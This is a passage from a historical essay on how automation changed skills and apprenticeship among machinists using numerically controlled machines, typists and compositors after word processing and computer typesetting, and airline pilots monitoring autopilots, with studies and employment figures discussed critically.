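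Boustan and colleagues also compared 722 local labour markets between 1970 and 2000. Where exposure to CNC was higher, metalworking employed a smaller share of the population, but other manufacturing and, for men, trade employed a larger share. These gains roughly offset the loss, so most of the displacement did not lead to unemployment.

Union members kept their jobs more often. Non-union employment fell by about 15% for every 10 points of exposure, while union employment showed no relationship with exposure. The economists suspect that unions bargained for job security, but cannot rule out that they slowed the purchase of machines instead. When General Motors planned to bring CNC machines into its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees rather than opposing the machines. Among men in metalworking without a bachelor's degree, 10 more points of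 exposure also raised enrolment in higher education by about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of around 5%.

A job guarantee protects people who already have the job. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, another chapter of the 1984 assessment, observes that firms typically automate while business is growing, which lets them adjust their workforce through attrition, by not replacing people who leave. Attrition is kinder than dismissal, but it removes jobs that beginners would otherwise have filled. Boustan and colleagues count workers, not vacancies for beginners, so their results are compatible with such a loss but do not measure it.

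### Who wrote the programs

The remaining machinists' work depended heavily on who wrote and corrected the programs. OTA's researchers spent a day at each of seven small New England workshops, with 10 to 200 employees each, and several days at each of three large companies, including an aircraft manufacturer. They interviewed a small, non-random group of people, so their findings show what was possible but not how common it was.

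All the owners of the small workshops said NC let them run their machines productively with less-skilled workers than manual machines required, though most still stressed the usefulness of highly skilled people. Workers who had learned mainly on NC preferred it, but machinists with long experience on manual machines disliked it unless they had become involved in programming, because planning had been the part of the job that used their skill.

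The aircraft manufacturer had moved most of the planning to programmers. Its machinists still controlled the speeds and feeds (how fast the tool turns and how fast it advances), and the company needed their expertise to monitor the cut. But they found it hard to stay engaged in a process they seldom touched, and complained of boredom, as Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict. They also depended on more people. On a conventional machine, one of them said, "it's pretty much just between you and the machine", whereas an NC job could stop because of a mistake in programming, planning or tooling.

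CNC made this division less necessary. Punched tape was awkward to alter, but with a computer at the machine, an operator could edit or write programs there. OTA recommended that operators write their own programs unless there was a compelling technical reason not to, such as a complex program that needs hours of concentration away from the noise of the shop floor. It also suggested that machinists take turns in the programming department and return periodically to manual machines. Each of these practices already existed in a limited form in at least one of the seven workshops. Owners had a reason not to expand them, since they would lose some control if machinists did more of their own planning.

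In 1986, the management researcher Maryellen Kelley compared case studies from several countries and found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little evidence of a general rise in skill. The effect on skill varied with the type of machine, industrial relations, unexpected technical trouble and how the firm had previously organised work. She distinguished three management policies: Taylor's scientific management, a "technocentric participative" approach and a "worker-centered participative" one.

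Case studies cannot show how typical each policy was, so Kelley used a national survey of production managers from 1986 and 1987. The survey covered more than 1,300 metalworking plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged* (1988). More than half of the plants had no computer-controlled machines, and only 11% of all machine tools were computer-controlled. Three decades after NC went on sale, most American machinists were probably still working on machines without it.

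*New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) uses the survey to examine which plants let blue-collar workers take on programming. Plants with similar machines and products divided the work differently, so the technology and the product market were not enough to explain the choice. Small plants that belonged to small firms tended to give machinists the most opportunity to program, even after allowing for technical and economic conditions. This agrees with Kuttner's description of small workshops, but not with Kuttner's belief that they owned nearly all the machines.

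Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, found that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control of the machines in many plants. For example, office staff might write the first version of a program, and the machinist might correct it after the first cut. In such cases, the machinist and the programmer each have part of the skill.

In another analysis, Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently where production workers did more of the programming and where each worker looked after more machines. Unionised plants were also more efficient than others. The finding about programming weakens the view that managers took programming away from machinists simply to raise output. It does not prove that shop-floor programming causes efficiency, because a plant that already has capable machinists has more reason to let them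 program and is also more likely to run well.

By the end of the 1980s, there was enough research on numerical control for Adler and Borys (1989), in *Automation and Skill*, to review it as three generations of work. Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, used wage surveys of American machinery manufacturers to follow 57 machining jobs through thirty years of NC. Average skill across these jobs fell by about 1%, or did not change significantly, depending on the measure.

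We would expect an average close to zero if some employers took planning away from machinists while others added programming to their jobs. That average is consistent with the accounts of machinists at the aircraft plant, whose own work had become duller. It is also consistent with the later employment figures, because an industry can employ far fewer production workers while the remaining jobs require about as much skill on average. The average doesn't show what individual machinists could do, and finding that out requires testing them.

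### Britain and Germany

British and West German firms bought similar machines, but British firms tended to give programming to a separate office, while German firms more often left some of it to machinists who had completed an apprenticeship. In *The Impact of NC Machinery upon Manufacturing Industry*, Chiles (1986) compared skill patterns in the two countries and found that German companies made more use of higher-level skills on the shop floor.

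Chiles also studied NC in the north-east of England, following seven companies for three years and surveying 34 in the first half of 1986. Small subcontractors there had departed from the British pattern and adopted something like the German one, with a highly skilled shop floor, and they had survived a severe recession. Companies that had used NC to deskill the shop floor shrank sharply over the same period. This doesn't establish that deskilling caused the decline, since small subcontractors differ from large manufacturers in much more than who writes the programs, and large factories were shrinking across the country.

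Chiles also found that some companies had adopted NC with so little foresight that only a handful of employees had the essential skills. In one case this led to the company's closure. Moving knowledge from the shop floor to an office need not reduce the total at first, but it can leave a firm dependent on two or three people, with nobody working beside them and learning to replace them.

Apprenticeship could plausibly explain the difference between the countries. A German employer with several workers who could already read a drawing, choose tools and plan a sequence of cuts needed to teach them only how to write the plan as code. An employer whose operators had each learned one machine would have had to teach them the planning as well, so hiring a programmer would have been cheaper. If so, the narrow training that British engineering firms adopted before the First World War may still have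 influenced how they used a machine of the 1970s. Chiles's comparison fits this explanation but can't test it, because the two countries also differed in their unions, products and management customs.

Training made shop-floor programming easier but did not guarantee it, because some German managers also wanted to replace skill, as Smith notes. OTA cites West German researchers who proposed staffing a whole automated system with skilled workers, who would rotate through its jobs and do some of the programming. In 1984 nobody knew whether this would last.

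The machine itself explains part of the division. Once a program guides the cutter, the person running the 200 plates no longer needs to be able to make them by hand, and reorganizing jobs cannot restore that need. Batch size also matters. A workshop that changes designs every 50 pieces constantly needs new programs, so a machinist who writes them has varied work, but a plant that makes 2,000 of each design has far less programming to share. The evidence suggests that employers' choices explain the rest. Similar plants gave programming to different people, and CNC made it easier to return the task to the shop floor but did not require employers to do so.

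Those choices depended on a supply of people who could plan a job, and in the early 1980s most of these people had learned on manual machines. Most of the managers and machinists OTA interviewed in the small workshops considered manual training an important prerequisite for good work on NC. OTA could not tell why. They may have believed that a newcomer cannot learn machining from an NC machine, or they may only have noticed that employers often trained NC operators on a single machine, without teaching them to plan the work or set it up.

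## What newcomers learned at computer-controlled machines

One could test whether machinists need manual training first by comparing people who began on manual machines with people who began on CNC. Martin and Beach (1992) made a related comparison in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, giving 45 people in the American machining industry the same problems, based on real jobs, in interviews of about two hours.

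Eight of the 45 participants were operators, who ran machines that someone else had set up. Ten were traditional setup machinists, who planned and prepared jobs on machines without computers. Twenty were CNC machinists; nine of them had written 5 to 25 programs, and eleven had written at least 100. The other seven were engineers who had each written at least 50 programs, although five of them had never made a part on a machine.

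### Planning and programming a connector

Each person received a drawing of a cylindrical electrical connector with holes, grooves, flat faces and a thread. They said what they would have to think about before starting, chose tools, put the operations in order and looked for another order that would work. They then wrote instructions for cutting the thread and for the operation just before it. The traditional machinists wrote theirs in English, and most of the others used code.

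| Group | Opening remarks that linked two considerations | Listed practical steps when planning | Average syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 21% | 60% | – |
| Traditional setup machinists | 28% | 60% | – |
| CNC machinists, 5–25 programs | 20% | 43% | 2.75 |
| CNC machinists, 100 or more programs | 57% | 36% | 1.5 |
| Engineers | 39% | 0% | 2.5 |

Experienced CNC machinists most often made remarks linking one part of the job to another, such as that the metal would determine the cutting tools. Traditional machinists tended to start with physical steps, such as fitting the cams that drive the tools. The engineers talked about general principles and costs, and Martin and Beach doubt that they were planning at all.

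Experienced CNC machinists also described a job in an order closer to that of a program. In a random sample of five from each group, the CNC machinists jumped forward or back in their descriptions an average of 1.2 times, compared with 2.6 for traditional machinists. Martin and Beach conclude that programming reorganises how a machinist thinks. But they didn't follow anyone over time, and the CNC machinists had more schooling and had more often chosen the trade deliberately, so they may have thought differently before they wrote any programs.

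Ten people, including five of the operators, could not or would not write the instructions. About two-thirds of the traditional machinists wrote something specific enough to resemble a program, usually with exact dimensions from the drawing, but they mostly left out the machine settings that only CNC requires.

An expert who was both a programmer and a machinist read the programs without knowing who had written them, and judged only 25% to 36% of them runnable. The engineers wrote fluently but omitted practical details that a program needs to work. Even the experienced CNC machinists did worse than the programmers Martin and Beach had watched in real workshops, although few of the test programs were longer than ten lines. The low scores therefore reflect the effect of writing code on paper, away from the machine, as well as skill.

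### A broken drill and a part of the wrong size

The last task was to advise a colleague whose job had gone wrong. In the first case a drill had broken, either because metal chips had clogged the hole or because the program lacked a command. Martin and Beach had seen an experienced programmer scold a novice for leaving out such a command.

Most people outside the operators' group blamed something mechanical, usually chips. The operators guessed many different causes. Only two people suggested a programming error, and both were operators with little experience who had taken a programming class. None of the 20 CNC machinists mentioned it, despite their expertise. The machinists may have been right to think of chips first, if chips break far more drills than bad code does.

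In the second case, the finished part had the wrong dimensions because of either a wrong number in the program or a badly mounted tool. The groups with CNC experience mainly blamed the program, and the traditional machinists tended to blame the position of the tool. This contrast means little, because Martin and Beach had told everyone without CNC experience to imagine a manual machine, which has no program.

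The number of explanations people could think of is more informative. For the broken drill, all the operators and less experienced CNC machinists offered alternative explanations, compared with 89% of the traditional machinists and experienced programmers and 57% of the engineers. For the wrong dimensions, the operators and less experienced CNC machinists thought of fewer explanations than the experts did. Martin and Beach suggest that beginners can guess freely about a common accident, while experts go straight to the most likely cause. When a fault is less common, they suggest, beginners run out of guesses but experts can still draw on experience.

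Martin and Beach conclude that these differences had more to do with machining experience than with programming experience. That is plausible, but the study cannot fully separate the two, because the less experienced programmers were also less experienced machinists.

### The beginners who were missing

With groups of 7 to 11 people, one person answering differently can change a percentage by ten points or more. Martin and Beach also devised their measures after collecting the answers, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. And they recruited most of the engineers from a single source.

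The study's most serious limit is that all 20 CNC machinists had already set up manual machines. It includes nobody who learned machining entirely on CNC, who would be the closest counterpart to a junior engineer learning to program with AI. Martin and Beach suspected that learning code without experience of metal and tools might be less useful or even counterproductive, but they left open whether a novice could acquire equivalent skills through CNC.

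The operators are the nearest substitute. They had worked at machines for about eight years on average, yet they did not plan systematically, and most did not write the machines' instructions. Running a machine that someone else has prepared may teach little about preparing one. But half of the operators had not finished high school, and people in less skilled jobs could seldom afford courses, so the work may not explain the gap.

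### Learning in a prototype workshop

For *Becoming a Machinist in a Changing Industry* (1999), Hungwe observed and interviewed 13 machinists over 12 weeks in 1996, watching them do their ordinary work instead of setting them problems. They worked in a workshop where an American car manufacturer made prototype parts, mostly for engines. Twelve were qualified toolmakers and one was an apprentice. Some used manual machines, some wrote and ran their own CNC programs, and the rest either wrote programs in an office or ran those programs on the shop floor.

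The main development work had moved to CNC, but apprentices still spent over 80% of their 8,000 hours of practical training on manual machines. Hungwe's observations show where that experience helped. Two machinists, whom Hungwe calls Matt and Mark, were testing a new program on a block of steel. Matt ran it one line at a time and controlled the machine's speed with a dial. He listened to the drill and stopped after each hole to compare the part with the drawing and the code. When the drill passed too close to a clamp, he changed the program so that the drill withdrew further. Even so, the program contained an error that neither man caught in time, and they had to scrap the part.

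Mark had been in the trade for about 16 years and had run CNC machines for ten of them. He was learning to test new programs when he found a gap in his knowledge of tapping. A tap cuts a screw thread inside a hole, and it must advance by one thread for every turn or it may break. At 100 turns a minute and 16 threads per inch, it should advance 100/16, or 6.25, inches a minute.

Mark could tap a hole by feel on a manual machine. In ten years on CNC, he had never needed the formula for the feed rate, because someone else had always put the number in the program. When he tried the calculation himself, he got 158.75, but the figure in the program was 6. Matt had to point out that Mark's formula was in millimetres. Another colleague added that his own practice was to multiply the calculated figure by 0.9, because the tap holder usually stretches a little. This is a small case of an experienced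 machinist never having acquired a skill. Mark knew from his manual training how the cut should behave, but he could not check the number until he had learned the calculation as well.

When a steel bar began to chatter at 1,200 turns a minute, Tom, an apprentice, checked a chart that listed 1,900 and suggested raising the speed. His trainer, Bill, replied that the chart was meant for ideal conditions, whereas this long, thin bar had little support. The experienced machinists rarely used such charts. They judged speed by sound, by feel and by the colour of the chips, which turn blue when the tool is getting too hot. Tom had already completed nearly 9,000 hours of training, most of it on manual machines, but did not yet have Bill's judgement. One apprentice is too few to show how long that judgement usually takes to develop.

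The programmers in the office had difficulty tracing faults. One of them, Dan, described parts on screen using graphical software. He said he could teach someone to program a fairly simple part in an afternoon, but that faults had become harder to find. If the graphics looked right, he had to check the intermediate language the software produced, and then the CNC code underneath. The first people in the workshop to use the software had already written programs in a language much like the intermediate one. The workshop had since dropped that older language, so later learners would see its equivalent only inside the software. Hungwe recommends teaching the intermediate language separately first, so that learners can connect it with code they already understand.

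The division of work also limited who could learn. The company needed only a small group of practised programmers. John, a machinist with 12 years' experience, had joined partly to learn CNC but was last in line because training went by seniority. Another machinist, Bernard, got into programming by taking a community college course. Ed, a programmer for 25 years, wanted to teach ambitious younger colleagues but feared he would become less efficient if they did more of the programming.

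### From the pulp to the screen

Machinists at CNC machines could still hear the cut, but some factory workers lost nearly all direct contact with the material. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes pulp mills whose operators had once judged the process partly by touch and smell. Computerisation moved them to control rooms, where they had to work out the state of the process from figures on a screen. Zuboff called the older skills "action-centered" and the newer ones, which involved reasoning from abstract data, "intellective".

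Operators who had worked beside the process could connect a number on the screen with pulp they had handled. That experience helped them during the change, but it makes them poor evidence about later recruits, who would know the process only from the screen. Martin and Beach's study has the same weakness. Both cases resemble the situation that worried Bainbridge, in which automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators.

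### Why courses begin with manual machines

One of Hungwe's CNC operators finished his apprenticeship wishing he had spent more time on CNC. He later decided that apprentices should spend very little time on it, because someone good on manual machines could learn CNC quickly. Many instructors agree. *Human Touch* (Eastman, 1999) describes a 32-week course in Binghamton, New York, in which students first learned to measure, mark out and shape metal at a bench. They then drilled holes in the metal cubes they had made, and moved on to turning and milling. They started CNC only when they could make parts on manual machines without help. Their instructor, Ron Bailey, said that he could teach programming to anyone with a reasonable education, but would "want to stand back" when that person started the machine.

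By 2025 some people in the trade were openly rejecting the practice of teaching manual machines before computer-controlled (CNC) ones. Tate (2025), in *Workholding Insights*, defends manual machines against a LinkedIn post that argued students should begin on five-axis machining centres, which can tilt the tool or the part as well as move it in three directions. The post argued that "outdated" methods would leave students unable to work in modern factories. According to an article in the trade magazine *Cutting Tool Engineering*, students already move to CNC before they have spent enough time on manual machines. If that is right, people who learned mainly on CNC are now entering the trade.

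Defenders of manual training give several reasons for it. The same article argues that students need to see, hear, smell and feel metal being cut, and to break some tools, before they can recognise a good cut. A lecturer at Iowa State University told MSC Direct, a tool distributor's magazine, that all his students first turn a stepped shaft, because otherwise they will snap a lot of tools before they make a good part. MoldMaking Technology's *Apprentice Training Series* recommends the surface grinder because it teaches apprentices to appreciate accuracy and surface finish. CNCCookbook's *Should CNC Machinists Learn Manual Machining First?* (2024) does not treat manual training as a requirement, but its author found it very helpful to learn manually first because that limited the number of new ideas to master at once.

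These reasons don't all require a manual machine. A teacher who wants to limit new ideas could start with a very simple CNC job. A teacher who wants to train the senses has to let students cut metal, but Matt's test shows that a machinist can listen and watch at a CNC machine too. On a manual machine, students also feel the resistance of the cut in their hands, and they have to decide every movement because no program does it for them.

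Two of Eastman's other interviewees qualify the case for manual training. Mike Lynch, who trained people in CNC, said that software could now choose cutting conditions, so someone with only a basic knowledge of machining could become a good programmer, though he still thought more knowledge made a better one. Ian Yellowley, a professor of mechanical engineering, thought small manual mills were useful for learning what speeds and feeds mean. But he thought they would not prepare a student for a 30-horsepower machining centre, and he wanted people to learn on the kind of machine they would program.

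Much of the support for starting on manual machines comes from people who learned that way and know it worked for them. They cannot know how well they would have done if they had spent the same hours on computer-controlled (CNC) machines. To compare the two approaches, a school would have to train two groups of beginners for the same number of hours, starting one on manual machines and the other on CNC, and then ask both to find faults in programs they had not written.

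## Typists and typesetters after word processing

People in machining still argue about whether newcomers should start on manual machines, but hardly anyone thinks an office worker should start on a typewriter or a newspaper designer with metal type. Between about 1970 and 2000, computers took over most of the work of typists and typesetters, and few people now have their skills. If losing a trade's skills usually does harm, some of that harm should be visible in letters and newspapers.

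### What a typist could do

ASU's *Word Processors and Typists* defines the job as typing letters, reports and forms from a rough draft, corrected copy or a voice recording. On a typewriter, speed was of little use without accuracy, because each key printed its letter at once. The typist had to rub out each mistake on the original and on any carbon copies. If a manager added a paragraph to the second page of a ten-page report, the typist might have to retype nine pages and could make new mistakes on any of them.

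Typists had to plan a page's layout before typing it. Most typewriters gave every character the same width, so a typist could center a heading by counting. A 25-character heading on an 85-character line left 60 spaces, so she started it 30 spaces from the left edge. For a table, she found the longest entry in each column and divided the remaining space between the columns. A good typist also corrected the manager's spelling and grammar, and asked about sentences that made no sense.

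A word processor stored the text, so typists could correct it on a screen before printing it and no longer needed to type ten pages without an error. The software moved the later lines to make room for a new paragraph, and centring a heading took one command. Typists still needed to know grammar to correct a manager's mistakes.

### Typing pools and blocked promotion

Large offices had gathered typists into pools long before computers. In the 1970s many firms turned these pools into word processing centres, partly because the new machines were too expensive to leave idle on a secretary's desk. Managers sent in drafts or recordings, a supervisor shared out the work, and a typist might never meet the person whose letters she typed. Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* cites James Driscoll of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who regarded word processing as mere mechanisation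 and kept the word "automation" for systems in which machines exercise wide discretion.

The sociologists Evelyn Nakano Glenn and Roslyn Feldberg (1977) argued in *Degraded and Deskilled* that large organisations were narrowing clerical jobs and controlling them more closely. They described clerical career ladders as short and largely separate from management's. Most writers on office work agreed that it had become less skilled, according to the chapter *De-Skilling and Technological Change*, which lists Glenn and Feldberg alongside Braverman.

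For *White-Collar Proletariat* (1984), Rosemary Crompton and Gareth Jones studied a bank, an insurance company and a local authority in England. They found that most clerical jobs there had become routine, partly because of computers. Young men usually passed through these deskilled jobs on the way to better ones, while most women stayed. Promotion favoured people with unbroken service and qualifications gained after joining, which put women who left to raise children at a disadvantage. The men's prospects were good partly because so many women were not competing with them.

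Neither study is specifically about typists, and both describe jobs rather than test what people could do. But blocked promotion also affects learning. A typist in a word processing centre sees only the letters to be typed, whereas a secretary who sits near a manager also overhears telephone calls and finds out why a letter has to be worded carefully.

### From a million typists to forty thousand

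Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, converted American census figures to a single set of categories. The number of typists rose from 548,000 in 1960 to 1.04 million in 1970, then fell to 800,000 in 1980, before the IBM personal computer went on sale. Their 1950 figure of 61,000 is hard to believe, because it implies a ninefold rise in ten years and comes from data they had to convert twice. The number of secretaries grew by almost 1.2 million during the 1970s, so some typists may simply have been given a new title.

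Forecasts varied widely. Science for the People cites a Business Week report that 38 million of America's 50 million white-collar jobs would eventually be automated, while Hunt and Hunt saw no persuasive evidence of a significant decline in clerical jobs. They noted that clerical employment had grown by about 4 million between 1972 and 1982, and attributed some 3 million of that to general economic growth. But their forecast was for clerical work as a whole, and typists' jobs continued to decline. An official table, *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12*, lists 241,000 word processors and typists in 2002. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists 40,400 for 2025 and projects 26,500 for 2035. The job categories changed over the period, but more than nine in ten of the typing jobs of 1970 have gone.

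Letters still had to be typed, and managers began to type their own. They typed slowly and made many mistakes, but this was tolerable because a mistake now took a second to correct. This arrangement did not necessarily save money, since an hour of a manager's time costs more than an hour of a typist's.

### How compositors set type

A compositor arranged type into lines and pages for printing. Isidore Cannon entered the trade in London in 1942 and served a seven-year indentured apprenticeship, with day release to a printing school. He writes in *The Compositor in London* that the work required a good education, nimble fingers, knowledge of typefaces and an eye for design.

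A hand compositor picked metal letters from a case, spaced each line to the exact width of the column, and returned every letter to its place after printing. The Linotype machine, invented in the 1880s, cast a whole line in hot lead alloy when an operator typed it on a 90-key keyboard. Printers melted the line down afterwards, so nobody had to put letters back. Despite replacing much of this handwork, the machine created jobs. According to APWU (2003), a postal union's history of the printers' union, faster typesetting let newspapers print more pages, which required more typesetters. Cannon notes that the machine operators were generally former hand compositors.

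Linotype operators still decided where each line should end. Suppose a column is 120 units wide, and the words that fit take up 84 units, with five gaps between them. Each gap has to be (120 − 84)/5 = 7.2 units, which leaves ugly holes in the line. If the operator can hyphenate the next word, and its first part with the hyphen takes 18 units, the words fill 102 units and the six gaps are (120 − 102)/6 = 3 units each. An experienced operator judged this quickly, hundreds of times a day, and had to know where a word could properly be divided.

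Engineers then split typesetting into separate steps. In teletypesetting, an operator punched a paper tape, usually on a typewriter keyboard, and the tape drove a casting machine in the next room or another town. The operator still chose the line endings. In photocomposition, light flashed through a film negative of the alphabet and printed the letters on photographic paper, which compositors cut up and pasted into pages. Finally, computers calculated the line endings from stored letter widths and hyphenation rules, so the keyboard operator needed few skills beyond a typist's.

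The New York Times had already tried using typists. In the late 1940s it hired 350 typists and other extra staff in case the printers went on strike. According to Time's *Manhattan Project*, they produced a 48-page trial edition on Vari-Type machines, a kind of typewriter, without any printers. It looked almost the same as the ordinary paper, but with larger type. The trial suggests that readers would have noticed little difference, but a run of a few hundred copies at a cost of $20,000 a week doesn't show that typists could have replaced compositors economically.

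### Cockburn's compositors

*Brothers* (1983), by the sociologist Cynthia Cockburn, studies London newspaper compositors as they moved from the Linotype to computerised photocomposition. It draws on interviews with fifty skilled print craftsmen, according to Blackwell's. According to extracts in Whiki's *Cockburn 1983*, a set of reader's notes, the men's speed on the Linotype keyboard was of no use on the new machines, which had a typewriter layout. One manufacturer sold a computer keyboard with the Linotype layout, and operators could have chosen the board they preferred at the start of each shift. But Cockburn found that most manufacturers and employers thought it economically and politically important to get rid of the old layout.

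Cockburn writes that the men also minded the new work because it felt like "a woman's job". They had tended hot, noisy machinery that they understood, and now they typed on light plastic keyboards and pasted paper. If the circuitry failed, they waited for a technician. They could either regard themselves as completely deskilled or admit that many typists were as skilled as they were.

Cockburn's history casts doubt on whether composing ever required a man with seven years' training. In Edinburgh, women had worked as compositors for nearly forty years when the men's union campaigned against them in 1909. They also operated most of the city's Monotype machines, whose keyboards were much like a typewriter's. In 1910 the employers agreed to take on no new female learners for six years. A few years earlier, the secretary of the London compositors' union had admitted to an official committee that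 nothing about the work made it unsuitable for women. But in a 1904 study of women printers, Ramsay MacDonald, later prime minister, observed that employers often taught them to do narrow tasks extremely well and never taught them the whole job. Edinburgh's experience therefore shows that people could learn typesetting without a full apprenticeship, but not that they could learn the rest of the craft that way.

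### The New York agreement of 1974

In New York the printers' union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, had close to a veto over new machinery. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) describes how its members reset advertisements that arrived ready to print, then melted down the metal. After a 114-day strike and lockout in 1962–63, the newspapers accepted strict limits on typesetting tape. The New York Post later gave up a typesetting computer when the union demanded half of the wage savings, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

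Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, contrasts this campaign with the attitude of multi-occupation unions, which cautiously accepted automation. A union with members in growing occupations can withstand job losses in one of them, but Local 6 represented only a single occupation.

The printers' union lost its power in 1974, when managers at the Daily News brought out the paper without the printers. *Working-Class New York* (Freeman, 2021) describes the eleven-year contract that followed at the News and the Times. It guaranteed work for life to about 1,800 printers, including regular substitutes. In return, the newspapers could automate as much as they liked, abolish old work rules and shrink the workforce by not replacing people who left. They offered a $2,500 bonus to printers who retired and gave each of the others a six-month paid leave. Members approved the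 contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The Times ran 160 Linotype machines until 2 July 1978, when it produced its last issue set on them, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*.

Helen Zalph, a Daily News printer, described the result in a 1981 interview (History Matters, *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*). She said half the printers had gone and the rest were doing almost double the work. Printers no longer had to know typefaces or type sizes, because "the computer knows it". She regretted this but accepted that the paper did not need as many printers.

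Freeman calls the job guarantees a magnificent accomplishment for the printers who received them, and those workers avoided the poverty that followed many factory closures. But in exchange, the union gave up jobs that younger people would otherwise have entered. A newspaper that has more printers than it needs and cannot dismiss any of them has no reason to take on an apprentice.

Nationally, the number of compositors and typesetters had already fallen from about 193,000 in 1960 to 163,000 in 1970, according to the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*. The evidence on apprentices is thinner. Frank Romano, a professor emeritus at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told WhatTheyThink, a printing trade publication, that American printing apprenticeships depended on the unions and declined as union membership fell. He gives no figures, and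 weaker unions may explain only part of the decline, since the work was disappearing at the same time. When Cannon went back to the London firm that had trained him, he found that less-skilled computer operators had replaced all the compositors.

New York's construction electricians made a very different bargain in 1962, when their union won a shorter working week and in exchange let employers use more apprentices. Freeman reports that the union signed up 1,020 apprentices that year, including over two hundred African Americans and Puerto Ricans, in a trade that had largely excluded them. Electricians had plenty of work, whereas the printers' trade needed fewer people each year.

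### Where the skills went

Software took over the skills that people could state as rules. Centring a heading and spacing a line are arithmetic, and a computer does both faster than any compositor. Hyphenation was harder, because English divides words by sound, origin and meaning. A program following simple rules may break "legend" into "leg-end". Better dictionaries made such mistakes rarer, and readers can spot them without training in typesetting.

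Other skills spread to people outside the trade. Typing became an ordinary part of office work, and desktop publishing gave anyone with a computer a choice of typefaces. *As the Ink Fades* (Brown, 2017) describes printing as moving from the type shop to office workers' desks. At their peak, about 4,000 specialist firms across North America set type for printers, publishers and advertising agencies, according to an article in WhatTheyThink. Photographic typesetting challenged these firms in the 1960s and 1970s, and desktop publishing did so in the 1980s.

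Some specialists remained. *From Gutenberg to Gates* reports on three rounds of research at Edinburgh printing firms between 1991 and 2006. Typesetting programs deskilled the work, but the older skills stayed relevant, and workers generally welcomed the new ones. They complained more about increased pressure. One retired London typesetter, commenting on Cannon's article, disagreed that computers had made the job easier. Earlier machines had divided the work, but in his experience one person with a computer could now do the whole job, including placing the pictures and running the type around them.

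The machinists who ran the printing presses had a different experience from the compositors. They had to change from letterpress to offset lithography in the same decades, and the historian Stein found that many of them retrained and kept their identity as craftsmen. The compositors' bitterness therefore seems to have come from what happened to their particular job, not simply from having to learn a new technology.

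The evidence that quality fell is weak. Only two commenters on Cannon's article mention falling standards. One is a compositor's daughter, who reports her father's view. The other, a man from the trade, says he has never seen so many "widows" and "orphans", single lines stranded at the top or bottom of a page. He may be right, but people who have lost a craft are likely to notice others' mistakes and forget how many their own generation made.

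Apprenticeship had not guaranteed good work either. In *Back to Fundamentals of Typography*, from the Alexander S. Lawson Archive, a trade columnist is surprised that an advertising agency has had to send compositors a list of elementary rules, many of which he thinks an apprentice should know by the middle of his training. *How You Can Help Build Craftsmanship Standards*, another column in the same archive, warns employers not to keep apprentices on routine tasks and adds that some employers charged customers the full rate for an apprentice's work.

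### Judging a page without making it

A manager who cannot type can still check a letter, because everything that matters about the typist's work is on the page. He can see whether the lines are straight, the spelling is right and the text matches what he dictated. A letter only has to be read, whereas a program can look right and then fail when it runs. So the loss of typing skill did not leave people unable to check the result. A letter with $15,000 where the draft has $51,000 can still look perfect, and the manager will find the error only by comparing it with the draft or remembering the figure. That takes care and knowledge of the business, but not the ability to type.

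Page design is partly like this. Readers can tell that a page is tiring or that they cannot find the start of an article, and an editor can compare two versions and choose the better one. But they may not know that the lines are too long or the gaps between words too wide, so repairing a bad page still takes someone with design skill. Cannon mentions that professional typographers had begun to take over this part of the compositor's work, so design was becoming a separate occupation that people could learn without first learning to set metal type.

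Copy-editing is a much worse fit. A copy-editor corrects a text before publication, and a reader can catch a misspelled word but usually not a wrong date or a misquoted judge, because the sentence reads just as smoothly with the error in it. At a newspaper, compositors and proofreaders also read each story, and some compositors learned a lot about language and public affairs from years of this work. Zalph explained that reporters with their own terminals could now correct a story without any printer seeing the change. If a newspaper lost someone who used to catch mistakes, its customers could not tell from the page. The skill at risk was checking facts and language. Compositors had practised it alongside typesetting, but a newspaper could have paid someone else to do it.

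## Airline pilots and the loss of manual practice

Unlike office managers, who can check a letter without being able to type, airline pilots who supervise an autopilot need to be able to do its job, because they have to fly when it disconnects. Researchers have also tested what pilots can still do without automation, and these tests are better evidence of skill loss than job titles or the memories of retired compositors.

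### What the automation does

Before departure, the crew enters the route into a flight management computer as a list of waypoints with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and advances from one waypoint to the next. A *flight director* shows on the pilot's display which way to steer to stay on the route. The autopilot moves the controls to follow this guidance, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. Another system monitors the equipment, alerts the crew to failures and often displays a recommended response.

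Pilots can switch these systems off in stages. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, they move the controls themselves but still follow the computer's cues. With both off, they have to read the basic instruments and decide on each movement, which pilots call flying on "raw data".

The rest of the time, the crew monitors. When the computer chooses where to begin the descent, for example, the pilots should check it with a rough calculation. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, so an aircraft that has to lose 30,000 feet should start down about 90 miles out. If the computer's figure is 60, the pilots should find out why. Monitoring is hard to sustain, as Bainbridge argued. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, a simulator study of professional pilots, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues found that with more automation, pilots flew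 more accurately and had a lower workload, but spent less time looking at important flight instruments.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots for about five hours each. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, with 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. They flew into Memphis, which most had never done before. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out mistakes.

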